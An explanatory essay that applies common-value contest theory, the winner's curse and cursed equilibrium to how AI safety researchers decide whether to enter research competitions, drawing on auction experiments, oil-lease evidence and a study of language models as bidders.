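# Entry and the winner's curse in common-value contests for AI safety research

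## What a common-value contest is, and how safety research resembles one

In a common-value contest, participants compete for a prize that is worth about the same to whoever wins it, but nobody knows its value beforehand. The losers do not get back what they spent. Economists use contest models to study industrial research, lobbying and litigation. AI safety research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended and resist misuse, produces similar situations.

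Suppose a foundation offers $400,000 for the best tool for finding backdoors in a language model, meaning inputs that trigger harmful behaviour its developers never saw in testing. Four teams consider entering: one at an AI company, one at a university, one at a nonprofit, and a researcher working alone. All four would look for traces of the backdoor in the model's internal activity, but nobody knows whether this approach can work on large models. Each team has run a small pilot and kept the result to itself. A serious attempt costs months of salaries and computing time. If the approach works, the team with the best tool gets the prize money and the credit, and the other three have spent their money for nothing. If it does not, no entry passes the foundation's test and the foundation pays nobody.

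### The parts of the model

Slides from the Nobel Prize (2020) on the economics award to the auction theorists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson describe bidders' values as private when they are entirely independent of each other, and as common when the item on sale is worth the same to every bidder. The backdoor prize is close to a pure common-value contest, since the $400,000 sum is public and the uncertainty is about whether anyone can earn it. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models a commercial research race with a similar unknown. Two firms each hold some evidence about how promising a project is, and both pay a running cost to stay in the race. A firm whose evidence is poor enough never starts.

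That evidence is a private signal, meaning imperfect information about the prize's value that only one participant has. In an invented example, the approach has even odds of working before anyone runs a pilot, and a pilot comes out encouraging 70 percent of the time if the approach works and 30 percent if it does not. A team with an encouraging pilot then puts the chance of success at 70 percent, which makes being the best team worth $280,000 on average. Seeing a rival's pilot as well would raise that estimate to 84 percent if the rival's result was encouraging and return it to 50 percent if it was discouraging. With private values, the rival's result would not change the team's estimate of what the prize is worth to it.

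Signals of this kind tend to be similar across teams, so a team with an encouraging pilot should think it 58 percent likely that any given rival has one too. Economists call this positive dependence affiliation. It also causes the winner's curse, the loss contestants suffer when they ignore that winning is evidence that they overestimated the prize. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), a study that puts language models in the place of human bidders, explains that a bidder with the highest of several signals should expect a value below that signal, and further below it the more bidders there are.

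The outside option, w, is what a participant would earn or achieve by doing something else. For the university group, w might be the papers it would write on another subject during the same months. *Costly Participation and Default Allocations in All-Pay Contests* (Shelegia and Wilson, 2022) counts forgone outside options as a cost of taking part, along with entry fees and set-up costs.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which no participant can gain by changing only their own strategy, given what they know. In many contests, it involves a mixed strategy, in which a participant chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. Suppose, for example, that only two of the teams compete, that any entry passes the test if the approach works, and that the team that spends more builds the better tool. If one team were sure to spend $100,000, the other could spend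 a dollar more and win. Any predictable amount can be outspent in this way, so each team has to make its spending unpredictable.

Rentschler and Turocy (2015), in *Two-bidder all-pay auctions with interdependent valuations, including the highly competitive case*, analyse two-sided contests of this form. Leaving ties aside, a team with signal k that spends b can expect

u(b) = Σ h(l|k) · V(k, l) · F(l, b) − b,

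where the sum runs over the signals l that the rival might have. Here h(l|k) is the probability that the rival has signal l, V(k, l) is the expected value of winning given both signals, and F(l, b) is the probability that a rival with signal l spends less than b. The last term, b, is outside the sum because the team pays it whether it wins or loses.

In the equilibrium with these invented numbers, a team with a discouraging pilot picks its spending at random, evenly between zero and $36,000, and on average breaks even. A team with an encouraging pilot picks evenly between $36,000 and $232,000 and expects to gain $48,000. If it spends $36,000, it beats only a discouraged rival. The chance that the approach works and the rival is discouraged is 21 percent, which is worth $84,000, or $48,000 after subtracting the spending. If it spends $232,000, it beats any rival, which is worth $280,000, or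 again $48,000 after subtracting the spending. Every sum in between does equally well, so the team has no reason to prefer one, and randomising is therefore stable. Winning lowers the encouraged team's estimate that the approach works from 70 percent to about 64.

### Two ways of choosing the winner

The calculation above assumed an all-pay auction, a contest that the highest effort wins for certain and in which everyone pays for their effort. The other standard form is the lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) describes it as a random allocation in proportion to what each participant invests, with everyone paying regardless of the outcome. If team i spends x(i), its chance of winning is

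p(i) = x(i) / (x(1) + x(2) + … + x(n)).

If one team spends $100,000 and another spends $50,000, the first team wins in an all-pay auction and has a two-in-three chance of winning in a lottery contest. In an ordinary auction with the same amounts as bids, the first team also wins, but the second keeps its $50,000 because only the winner pays.

Raising each x in the Tullock formula to a higher power gives a small lead in effort a larger effect on the odds, and in the limit the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which whoever puts in the most effort always wins. According to *Crowdsourcing with Tullock contests* (2017), all-pay auctions draw high effort from a few strong players, while Tullock contests draw moderate effort from a larger number of weaker players, and no general theory establishes which form yields more total effort.

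Safety research seems to include both contests that resemble all-pay auctions and contests that resemble lotteries. A public leaderboard with an agreed score is close to an all-pay auction. A hiring committee or a panel that judges submissions adds enough chance to make the competition more like a lottery. A race to be first is also like a lottery if discoveries come at random and at a rate proportional to effort, because a team's chance of being first then equals its share of the total effort.

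In both forms the losers pay too, and this changes what encouraging evidence means. Rentschler and Turocy give the example of a firm that is considering entering a new industry and privately learns that demand will be high. The prize is then larger, but competitors have probably learned something similar and will compete harder for it. A bidder who pays only on winning loses nothing when outbid, whereas a contestant who pays either way may lose the whole stake. In *The all pay, common value auction as a model of contests*, Radhi shows how this affects the conditions that guarantee an equilibrium in which better evidence leads to higher bids. Affiliated signals are enough in the standard symmetric auction where only the winner pays, but not in the all-pay auction. There, one sufficient condition is that the signals are not too strongly affiliated and that the expected value of the prize rises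 fast enough with each contestant's own signal.

The invented example meets a condition of this kind, but real safety teams might not. Rentschler and Turocy give shared public information and similar methods as reasons why rivals' signals would be strongly correlated. This suggests that signals would also be strongly correlated among safety teams that read the same papers and run their pilots on the same openly available models.

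### The rival prize and the public benefit

People sometimes say that safety researchers compete for a "shared prize", which can mean two things. It can mean a rival prize of common value, such as money, credit or a job, which is worth about the same to each team but can go to only one. It can also mean a public benefit, the part of a result's value that everyone enjoys, whoever produced it. For example, a working backdoor detector, once published, protects the users of every lab that adopts it, including labs whose teams lost.

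Safety work usually offers both a shared benefit and a rival prize, which create conflicting incentives. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that companies will tend to underinvest in safety measures that help people other than their customers, because those benefits don't bring in matching revenue. They also warn that the rival prize is not always large. Being first to market is often worth less than people suppose, because later entrants can use the leader's research for free. They also consider it a pessimistic simplification to treat companies as purely profit-driven, given how much the staff of AI companies care about the effects of their work.

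A small formula keeps the two apart. Let V be the rival prize, B what the team itself gains from living in a world that has the tool, x its spending, and p its chance of winning. Let q be the chance that somebody produces a working tool if the team enters, and q′ the chance if it stays out. Entering is then worthwhile when

pV + (q − q′)B − x > w.

We can infer that the public benefit should motivate a team only to the extent that its entry raises the chance that anyone succeeds, while the rival prize motivates it even if it merely displaces a team that would have succeeded anyway. In the two-team example, which is an extreme case, either team alone would produce a working tool if the approach works, so the second adds nothing to q but still spends $76,000 on average trying to win. The opposite failure is also possible. When a difficult problem has a large public benefit but no prize, each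 team may hope that another will take it on.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that compete for a rival prize under a shared danger. Labs compete for commercial leadership, and a catastrophe started by any one of them destroys what all of them have at stake. Each lab gets the full advantage of arriving early but counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. In the baseline scenario, three labs take 18 months to get through the "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would stretch this to 69 months. The inputs are illustrative (the 18 months is itself an assumption taken from a published scenario), so the mechanism matters more here than the size of the gap, which deserves little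 weight. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, the contest would disappear, and in the model the labs would slow to the coordinated pace. The kind of "shared prize" labs face therefore depends on how much of a result its producer can keep.

### How well the model fits

Two literature searches, the second made to check the first, found no published model of AI safety research that combines a common but uncertain value, private signals, sunk effort and outside options. One may still exist, but each of the closest models found lacks something important.

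*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) comes closest on the AI side. In its scheme, a regulator sets a minimum level of compliance and companies decide whether to submit a model. The regulator rejects models that fall short, pairs the rest at random, and gives the more compliant model in each pair an extra reward. Companies do not recover what they spend on compliance, so this is an all-pay auction with voluntary entry. However, the values are private. Google may gain more from deploying a model than Apple would, and neither company learns anything about its own gain from the other's behaviour, so there can be no winner's curse.

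Models of AI races leave out private evidence about the prize. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms push a technology forward under a risk of disaster that both know exactly. In the 2016 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, as summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), competitors may be unsure of one another's capability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the rate of safety learning as given and leaves the choice of how much to invest in safety research to companion work. Contest theory covers private evidence about the prize but leaves out AI. For instance, Wärneryd's *Information in Conflicts* studies a contest for a prize of common but uncertain value in which only one side is informed.

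Applying such results to safety research therefore takes a further step, which may be wrong even if the theorem is right. In this section and later ones, "by inference" marks a claim about safety research that depends on that step. Proven results and laboratory findings are cited by the name of the work they come from.

| Feature of safety research | Fit with the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how tractable a problem is | Good: a common unknown | Inference; Moscarini and Squintani model it for commercial research |
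| Teams hold unpublished evidence | Good: private signals | Inference; same model |
| Losers cannot recover their effort | Good: everyone pays | Inference; Rentschler and Turocy assume it for product research |
| Researchers have good alternative jobs | Good: a high w | Inference; Shelegia and Wilson treat it as a cost of taking part |
| Teams value a solution differently | Poor: values are partly private | Inference; Bornstein and colleagues assume it for compliance |
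| Runners-up get some credit | Poor: more than one prize | Inference |
| Teams cooperate | Poor: entrants no longer act alone | Askell and colleagues recommend joint research |
| Results build on each other | Poor: the contest is not a single round | Inference; safety knowledge accumulates in Gan |

Some of the poor fits are easier to fix than others. If teams value the prize differently, the model can split its value into a common part and a private part. The company team in the opening case, for example, would want the detector for its own products as well as the $400,000. If teams can earn partial credit, the model can include second and third prizes, which reduce the loss from not finishing first.

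Cooperation is harder to fit into the model, because two teams that pool their pilot results no longer have the private signals that the winner's curse depends on. Askell and colleagues list conditions that make cooperation between companies more likely, including high trust, large shared gains and little to lose if the other side does not reciprocate. These conditions suggest that a winner-take-all prize discourages cooperation by raising the potential loss, since a team that shares an encouraging pilot result may help a rival win.

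Research is also cumulative, and the contest models don't account for this. In the models, a losing team's effort produces nothing of value. But a team that publishes its failed attempt at a backdoor detector can save the next team several months. This suggests that the models overstate how much of the losing teams' work is wasted, though less so where teams don't publish their failures.

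## Estimating what the prize is worth if you win it

To avoid the winner's curse, a team needs to estimate what the prize will be worth if it wins, before it decides how hard to compete. Most of the evidence on the curse comes from ordinary auctions. Contests in which the losers also pay add a separate risk of overspending, but teams in them need to make the same correction.

### The correction, step by step

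Suppose that a nonprofit auctions the exclusive licence to a backdoor detector. Five companies submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder gets the licence and pays what it bid. The licence would earn the same amount for any of them, but nobody knows how much. Each company makes its own forecast, which is equally likely to fall anywhere within $20,000 of the truth. A company that forecasts $120,000 can correct its forecast in four steps:

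1. Estimate the value from its own evidence, which gives $120,000.
2. Suppose that it has won.
3. Ask what winning implies about the other companies' signals. If every company bids more when its forecast is higher, the other four forecasts were all below $120,000.
4. Estimate the value again with this information. The highest of five such forecasts is $13,300 too high on average, so the licence is worth about $106,700.

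The company should use the lower figure even though it does not yet know whether it will win, because its bid matters only if it wins. EconPort, an economics teaching site, similarly advises bidders to assume that their own estimate is the highest and to discount it before deciding how much to pay.

The $13,300 comes from a short calculation. Let V be the true value, e the largest possible error and n the number of bidders. The forecasts all lie between V − e and V + e, a range of length 2e. On average, n random points divide a range into n + 1 equal gaps, so each gap here is 2e/(n + 1) long. The highest forecast lies one gap below the top of the range. On average it therefore exceeds the truth by

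e − 2e/(n + 1) = e(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With n = 5 and e = 20 (in thousands of dollars), the expected overestimate is 20 × 4/6, or 13.3. A lone bidder makes no error on average. A second bidder raises the expected overestimate to 6.7 and a third to 10. It grows more slowly after that, so going from five bidders to ten adds only about 3, and it never reaches 20.

The formula works only when the possible values vary much more widely than the errors. If the company knew that licences of this kind always earn between $100,000 and $110,000, it should have lowered its forecast before considering its rivals. The errors must also be independent. If all five companies relied on the same flawed market report, the winner would learn nothing from winning about the error they shared. By inference, the correction cannot protect safety teams from a mistake they all make, such as trusting a benchmark that measures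 the wrong thing.

### Why careful bidders do not lose on average

In equilibrium, no bidder expects to lose money, because it could bid nothing and break even. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988), a review of the early evidence, treats the curse as an anomaly because it cannot occur if all bidders are rational. A careful bidder that wins still learns that its forecast was probably too high, but its bid already allowed for that.

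Casari and Cason (2016), in *Common Value Auctions with Voluntary and Qualified Entry*, give the size of this allowance for an experiment with five bidders. The value lies between 50 and 950, and each bidder sees a signal within 15 of it. A bidder who subtracts 10, the average overestimate, just breaks even. In equilibrium, a bidder with signal x bids

x − 15 + h(x),

where h(x) is 5 at a signal of 65 but less than 0.02 at a signal of 100, and smaller still above that. Most bidders therefore subtract almost exactly 15. The truth is never more than 15 below the signal, so this practically rules out a loss, and the winner earns about 5 on average.

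The same reasoning applies to the licence auction. If every company subtracts the full $20,000, the winner's average profit is $20,000 minus its average overestimate.

| Bidders | Average overestimate by the highest bidder | Winner's average profit if all subtract $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6,700 | $13,300 |
| 3 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 5 | $13,300 | $6,700 |
| 7 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $16,400 | $3,600 |
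| 50 | $19,200 | $800 |

Thaler notes that extra rivals affect the best bid in two opposing ways. A bidder has to bid more to beat them, but beating them also implies that the bidder has overestimated the prize by more. In this design the two effects nearly cancel, so the equilibrium bid hardly changes with the number of bidders. More competition reduces the winner's profit but doesn't turn it into a loss.

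Thaler also uses "winner's curse" for a milder outcome, in which the winner makes a smaller profit than it expected. If all five companies subtracted $15,000 as a profit margin and forgot the correction, the winner would expect to earn $15,000 but would earn about $1,700 on average.

A bidder with little to lose may rationally gamble by overbidding, because bankruptcy limits its losses. Casari and Cason describe the 1996 C-block auction of American radio spectrum, in which the winners could pay over ten years. The winning bids came to $10.2 billion, but several winners went bankrupt and many others returned their spectrum, so less than 10 percent of it ended up allocated as bid. We can't tell from these failures alone whether the bidders misjudged the value or gambled on it. A research group that spends a grant it need not repay presumably has a similar reason to gamble.

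### Evidence from oil leases

Kagel and Levin, in *Winner's Curse*, trace the idea to a 1971 paper by three petroleum engineers, Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, who claimed that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on early offshore leases. According to Thaler, the engineers wrote that the Gulf of Mexico had paid "something less than the local credit union" since 1950. They also found that bidders disagreed widely. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

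They proposed that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Its estimates can therefore be right on average for all the tracts it bids on but too high for the tracts it wins. The formal model in *On Competitive Bidding* later supported this hypothesis under more general conditions.

Capen recalled in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved* that he and his colleagues had simulated auctions using a lognormal distribution, in which errors multiply the true value instead of adding to it. These errors have no upper limit, so the curse keeps growing as more bidders join. If an error of one standard deviation doubles or halves an estimate, the highest of five estimates is typically about 2.2 times the true value, and the highest of fifty is nearly five times the true value. Estimates of what a research direction is worth can easily be wrong by a factor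 of ten, so they probably behave more like the lognormal case than the uniform example.

Later studies of the leases reached different conclusions about whether the companies had lost money. Thaler reports that Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau made different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices and concluded that the companies had made money overall. Even so, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by reducing all their bids, and the median bidder should have bid 68 percent of what it did.

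There is also evidence that companies understood part of the problem. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding*, a study of offshore leases in two regions, found that companies bid less when they faced more rivals for a tract of very uncertain value. It found no such pattern in a sale where companies already had experience with closely related tracts.

### Evidence from experiments

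Laboratory experiments avoid the argument over oil prices, because the experimenters know the true value of the prize. Bazerman and Samuelson, in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, tested business students in 48 auctions of jars filled with coins or other small objects. According to Thaler, each jar was worth $8, and the students underestimated this value, with an average estimate of $5.13. The average winning bid was still $10.01, so winners overpaid by an average of $2.01.

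Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiment, which Thaler also describes, had the same structure as the licence auction. The experimenters drew a value at random and gave each bidder a signal from a known range around it. Bidders began with about $10 and had to stop if they lost it all. They usually played first in groups of three to five and then in groups of six or seven. The small groups earned 65.1 percent of the equilibrium profit, but the large groups lost an average of $0.88 per auction, where the equilibrium profit was $4.68.

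The large groups lost money because people bid more aggressively against more rivals, when they should have become more cautious. Kagel, Levin and Harstad found the same pattern in second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The small groups earned 52.8 percent of the equilibrium profit, and the large groups lost $2.15 per auction instead of earning the predicted $3.95.

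People make the same mistake even when they have no rivals. In a takeover problem that Samuelson and Bazerman devised, a buyer makes one offer for a company worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owner, with every value equally likely. The company is worth 50 percent more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and the owner accepts any offer that at least matches it. An offer of $60 succeeds only if the company is worth $60 or less to the owner. In those cases, it is worth an average of $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer. Every positive offer loses money on average, but over 90 percent of the subjects made one, and most offered between $50 and $75.

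Practice did not help much. Weiner, Bazerman and Carroll gave the takeover problem to 69 business students 20 times, with real money and feedback after each round. Thaler reports that only five learned to offer a dollar or less and that the others showed no sign of learning.

Professional experience did not help either when the setting was unfamiliar. Dyer, Kagel and Levin tested construction managers, who regularly compete for contracts that go to the lowest bidder. In the laboratory the managers did no better than students. The researchers thought the managers avoided the curse at work through rules of thumb that suited their industry but did not carry over to a new setting.

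*Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) quotes the published 1989 paper on the managers as concluding that the curse is probably strongest in new markets and those where participants come and go. This suggests that AI safety research is vulnerable on both counts. New problems appear often, many researchers are newcomers, and a team may wait years to learn whether a project was worth the effort. Cohen and Li add that the curse fades among extremely experienced bidders. Some of that improvement comes from selection because, as Casari and Cason explain, bankruptcy removes the people who overbid most.

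### A model of the mistake

In 2005 the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed a model called cursed equilibrium. A cursed participant predicts correctly how often others take each action but underestimates how much those actions reveal about their information. The participant chooses the action a that maximises

(1 − χ) · E[u(a)] + χ · E₀[u(a)],

where u(a) is the payoff from the action. E is the correct expectation, which takes account of the connection between rivals' actions and the value of the prize. E₀ uses the same probabilities for the actions and for the value but treats them as unrelated. The parameter χ (the Greek letter chi) runs from 0 for a rational participant to 1 for a fully cursed one.

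In the licence auction, a cursed bidder makes only part of the correction. It takes the value of the licence on winning to be

x − (1 − χ) · e(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With a forecast of $120,000, a rational company estimates that the prize is worth $106,700 if it wins, a half-cursed company estimates $113,300, and a fully cursed company estimates $120,000.

*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) illustrates the mistake with a game in which Alice and Bob bid for both of their wallets together in a second-price auction. Each wallet holds between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and each player knows only what is in their own. Alice has $30, adds the $50 she expects Bob to have, and bids $80. If Bob reasons the same way, Alice wins only when he has less than $30. In those cases he has $15 and bids $65 on average, so Alice pays an average of $65 for wallets holding $45.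 If both had bid twice what was in their own wallets, Alice would have won in the same cases, paid $30 on average and made an average profit of $15.

The model can also predict bids that are too low. Suppose the company in the takeover problem is worth between $40 and $80 a share to its owner. The buyer's best offer is then $80, but a fully cursed buyer offers $65, because it overlooks that a higher offer also attracts more valuable companies. Cohen and Li report that Holt and Sherman induced offers that were too high or too low by changing the range of values. This is good evidence that buyers infer wrongly, since a simple desire to win would not explain the low offers.

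The model predicts the size of the mistake less accurately. In the original takeover problem, a fully cursed buyer who weighs the chance of acceptance against the profit offers $37.50, well below the $50 to $75 that most subjects offered.

Cursed equilibrium also assumes, awkwardly, that participants correctly predict how often their rivals act, though participants with enough experience to do that should also have noticed that they keep losing money. Cohen and Li therefore keep the mistake but drop the assumption of correct predictions. Their approach, cursed rationalizability, starts with every action and removes those that a cursed participant would not choose under any belief about what rivals might do. It repeats this with the remaining actions until no more can be removed.

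One of their examples is a game about entry. Conditions are good with a probability of 75 percent. An informed player knows whether they are good and takes part only if they are. An uninformed player then decides whether to enter. If the uninformed player enters, they gain 1 when the informed player takes part. When the informed player stays out, they lose 1 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones.

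A rational player realises that the informed player stays out only in bad conditions, so it values entry at 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5, or −0.5, and stays out. A cursed player also expects the informed player to stay out 25 percent of the time but does not connect this with bad conditions. It therefore expects an average loss of 2 in those cases, values entry at 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2, or 0.25, and enters.

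The new approach gives the same answer as cursed equilibrium in this game, but it doesn't assume that anyone has learned how often rivals take part. It therefore better suits contests that happen only once, which presumably include many research prizes. However, its predictions can be less precise, because in some games it allows bets that both rational play and cursed equilibrium rule out. Cohen and Li acknowledge that the experiments they re-examine cannot distinguish their approach from cursed equilibrium.

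### Language models as bidders

AI agents may also have to choose which research to pursue, so it matters whether they make this mistake. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* tested five language models in auctions, including two kinds of common-value auction. In the main design, three copies of one model bid against each other once, with instructions to maximise expected profit. The prize was worth between $20 and $29, and each bidder saw a signal that could be wrong by up to $20 in either direction. The researchers compared the results with figures from earlier experiments on people.

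| Bidder | Deviation from theory, first-price | Deviation from theory, second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Humans (earlier experiments) | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54.1% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.7% | 32.3% |

All five models deviated more in the first-price auction, as people do. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the group, deviated by less than 1.4 percent in sealed-bid auctions where bidders knew their own values, but made substantial errors when the value was common and uncertain.

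The exact percentages deserve little weight. Except for GPT-4o, each model's figures come from about 30 bids per format. The theoretical benchmark is also doubtful, because the standard formula assumes that values vary more than signal errors, but here they vary less. For example, the formula would have a bidder with a signal of $24 subtract $10 and value the prize at $14, although the prize is always worth at least $20.

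Winners' losses are better evidence because they do not depend on a benchmark. In first-price auctions with four GPT-4o bidders, the winner lost $2.54 on average and made a profit 24 percent of the time. With seven bidders, the average loss was $5.55 and no winner made a profit. In second-price auctions, the winner gained $1.30 on average with four bidders and lost $2.83 with seven.

People also do worse as the number of bidders rises, but the human figures are too inconsistent to compare the size of the effect with that in language models. According to the language-model study, Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiment found a loss of $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven, whereas Thaler reports profits in the small groups and a loss of $0.88 in the large ones.

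These experiments show that a model can bid so much that winning loses money, even when it has clear rules and is told to maximise profit. Applying this result to AI agents that choose research projects is an inference. An agent might do better if it could run another pilot, ask rivals for their results or work on something else, and it might do worse if nobody told it that it had rivals. The experimenters also gave each bidder an independent signal, whereas research agents that run on the same model would form their own estimates and might share the same errors, which the correction cannot remove. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

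### Signs that someone has skipped the correction

A team's records can provide the best evidence of whether it corrects enough for the winner's curse. Even a careful team will find that its first estimates were too high for the projects it won, so the estimates to check are the ones it used to decide how much to spend. If those also prove too high on average, the team has corrected too little or not at all. One disappointing project doesn't show this, because a careful team is sometimes unlucky.

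Other signs appear before the result is known. A team has probably skipped the correction if its estimate of the prize would be the same with two rivals as with twenty, or if learning of more rivals only makes it want to spend more, as happened with the bidders in Kagel and Levin's large groups.

A winning bid far above the second-highest is a weaker sign that the winner overestimated the prize. Thaler cautions that the gaps in the North Slope sale do not prove that anyone behaved irrationally. A team may have a good reason to value a project more than others do, such as better data or its own use for the result. The gap is more worrying if the team cannot explain why its rivals valued the project less, or if its only explanation is that it has succeeded in a different field.

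## Deciding whether to enter when you have other work to do

A researcher who knows how to estimate what a prize is worth, given that they win it, still has to decide whether to compete. Entering means giving up other work. The decision also depends on how many rivals will enter, and those rivals base their decisions on evidence the researcher cannot see.

### Five researchers and one direction

Suppose five researchers are considering the same new research direction, such as detecting deception from a language model's internal activity. As with the backdoor detector, the direction has an even chance of working, and each researcher has privately run a small test that is right 70 percent of the time, with independent errors. Researchers who got an encouraging result (optimists) put the chance that the direction works at 70 percent, and those who got a discouraging result (pessimists) put it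 at 30 percent.

All five decide at the same time. Anyone who enters gives up an outside option worth w, and every entrant is equally likely to win the lead on the direction. The lead is worth 100 if the direction works and nothing if it fails. For simplicity, all entrants put in the same effort, and w includes the value of that effort, so the only decision is whether to enter.

Let x be the probability that each researcher enters when the direction works. At least one of the five then enters with probability 1 − (1 − x)^5, and exactly one entrant wins. The five are in the same position, so each wins with a fifth of that probability. A researcher can win only by entering, which happens with probability x, so an entrant's chance of winning is

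S = (1 − (1 − x)^5) / (5x).

Entry is therefore worth 70S to an optimist and 30S to a pessimist. The number of rivals who enter when the direction fails does not affect either figure, because there is then nothing to win.

If everyone enters, x is 1 and S is one fifth, so entry is worth 14 to an optimist and 6 to a pessimist. Everyone enters as long as w is below 6. Once w passes 6, some pessimists stay out, which makes entry worth more to the rest. Each pessimist then enters with the probability that makes entry worth exactly w to them. When w is 7, for example, that probability is about 52 percent.

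When only optimists enter, x is 0.7 and S is 0.285, so entry is worth 8.55 to a pessimist and 19.95 to an optimist. The last pessimist therefore leaves when w reaches 8.55, and all the optimists enter until w reaches 19.95. Above that, optimists also randomise, and their entry probability falls as w rises. Nobody enters when w is above 70, because that is the value of entry to an optimist who is sure to be alone.

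| Outside option, w | Who enters | Chance that nobody tries a direction that works |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | Everyone | 0% |
| 6 to 8.55 | All optimists and some pessimists | Up to 0.2% |
| 8.55 to 19.95 | Optimists only | 0.2% |
| 19.95 to 70 | Optimists, with some probability | Rises from 0.2% to 100% |
| Above 70 | Nobody | 100% |

The table's figures depend on the assumption that researchers with the same evidence follow the same strategy. As the value of other work, w, rises, the chance that nobody tries a working direction grows slowly at first and then quickly. Raising w from 15 to 40 increases that chance from 0.2 percent to 18.8 percent, because each optimist then enters only 41 percent of the time. At a w of 60, the chance is 67 percent.

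A better outside option can make the contest more attractive to an optimist. As the value of the outside option, w, rises from 6 to 8.55, an optimist's gain from entering instead of taking it grows from 8 to 11.4, because pessimists leave the contest and their leaving raises the optimist's payoff from entering by more than w rises.

### How the winner's curse affects entry

Now suppose w is 22 and all the optimists still enter. An optimist wins 28.5 percent of the time if the direction works and 55.5 percent of the time if it fails, since a failing direction attracts fewer rivals. The overall chance of winning is 36.6 percent. Because winning is more likely when the direction fails, the chance that the direction works falls from 70 percent to 54.5 percent given a win. Entry is worth 36.6 percent of 54.5, or 19.95, less than the 22 that the optimist gives up.

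A fully cursed optimist, who does not connect rivals' entry with the quality of the direction, instead takes 36.6 percent of 70, which is 25.6. This researcher enters but gets only 19.95 on average. In a cruder version of the mistake, the researcher also overlooks that rivals tend to enter together, assumes that each enters independently 58 percent of the time, expects 23.8, and still enters. Rational optimists enter only 90 percent of the time at this w, which is just low enough to make entry worth 22.

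Even a partial mistake can cause harm. In the cursed equilibrium model, an optimist with a χ above about 0.36 would enter for certain at a w of 22 if the other optimists do. Pessimists can also overvalue entry. Once all the optimists have entered, entry is worth at most 8.55 to a pessimist, but a fully cursed pessimist values it at up to 14.2. This pessimist has correctly lowered their estimate of the chance of success to 30 percent but has not noticed that rivals will be few mainly when there is nothing to win.

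### What an empty field reveals

The five researchers could not see one another's decisions. Suppose instead that the last researcher, an optimist, decides after the other four and sees that none of them entered. That means less competition, but the others may have stayed out because they found discouraging evidence.

How much it reveals depends on what the others would have done with encouraging evidence. If all four ran a test and every optimist among them would have entered, then all four must be pessimists. Each discouraging test multiplies the odds that the direction works by 3/7. The last researcher starts with odds of 7 to 3, so the odds become

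(7/3) × (3/7)^4 = (3/7)^3 ≈ 0.079,

which is a probability of 7.3 percent. With w at 15, this optimist would have entered without seeing the field, expecting 19.95. After seeing it, the optimist should stay out, even though there is nobody left to compete with, because being alone in the field is worth only 7.3.

If none of the four rivals looked at the direction, their absence is not evidence about whether it will succeed, so the chance of success stays at 70 percent and the whole prize is available. If one rival looked and left, the chance falls to 50 percent. It falls to 30 percent if two did and 16 percent if three did. If the last researcher thinks each rival had an even chance of having looked, the estimate is 44 percent.

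When the outside option is high, an empty field is also weaker evidence against success, because even an optimistic rival might have stayed away. With w at 40 and the others entering as in the equilibrium above, an empty field lowers the chance of success only to 51 percent. Being the sole entrant is then worth 51, which is more than w, so the last researcher should enter.

The winner's curse suggests that a safety researcher who finds a neglected direction should ask why it is neglected before treating it as an opportunity. Few people may have considered it, perhaps because it became feasible only last month or requires an unusual mix of skills. It is more worrying if several well-equipped groups discussed the direction two years ago and never mentioned it again. Often the easiest way to find out is to ask the people most likely to have tried it.

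The estimate also depends on whether the absent rivals had separate evidence. If all four relied on the same pilot experiment, their absence counts as one discouraging result, and the estimate falls only to 50 percent, not to 7.3 percent.

### When the evidence arrives

In the example, researchers see their evidence before they decide whether to enter. Economists have studied this case and the opposite one, in which people have to pay to enter before they see any evidence of their own.

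Levin and Smith (1994), in *Equilibrium in Auctions with Entry*, analyse the case in which people pay first. There are N identical potential bidders, and each has to spend c to investigate the item and prepare a bid. If there is room for only some of them to make a profit, each enters with a probability q that satisfies

Σ C(N − 1, n − 1) · q^(n − 1) · (1 − q)^(N − n) · π(n) = 0.

The sum runs over the possible numbers of bidders n from 1 to N, C(N − 1, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose the n − 1 rivals who enter, and π(n) is a bidder's expected profit with n bidders, after subtracting c. The equation means that entry breaks even on average. The actual number of bidders is random, and sometimes nobody enters. Earlier models assumed that exactly the right number would enter, without explaining how bidders sorted themselves into those who entered and those who stayed out.

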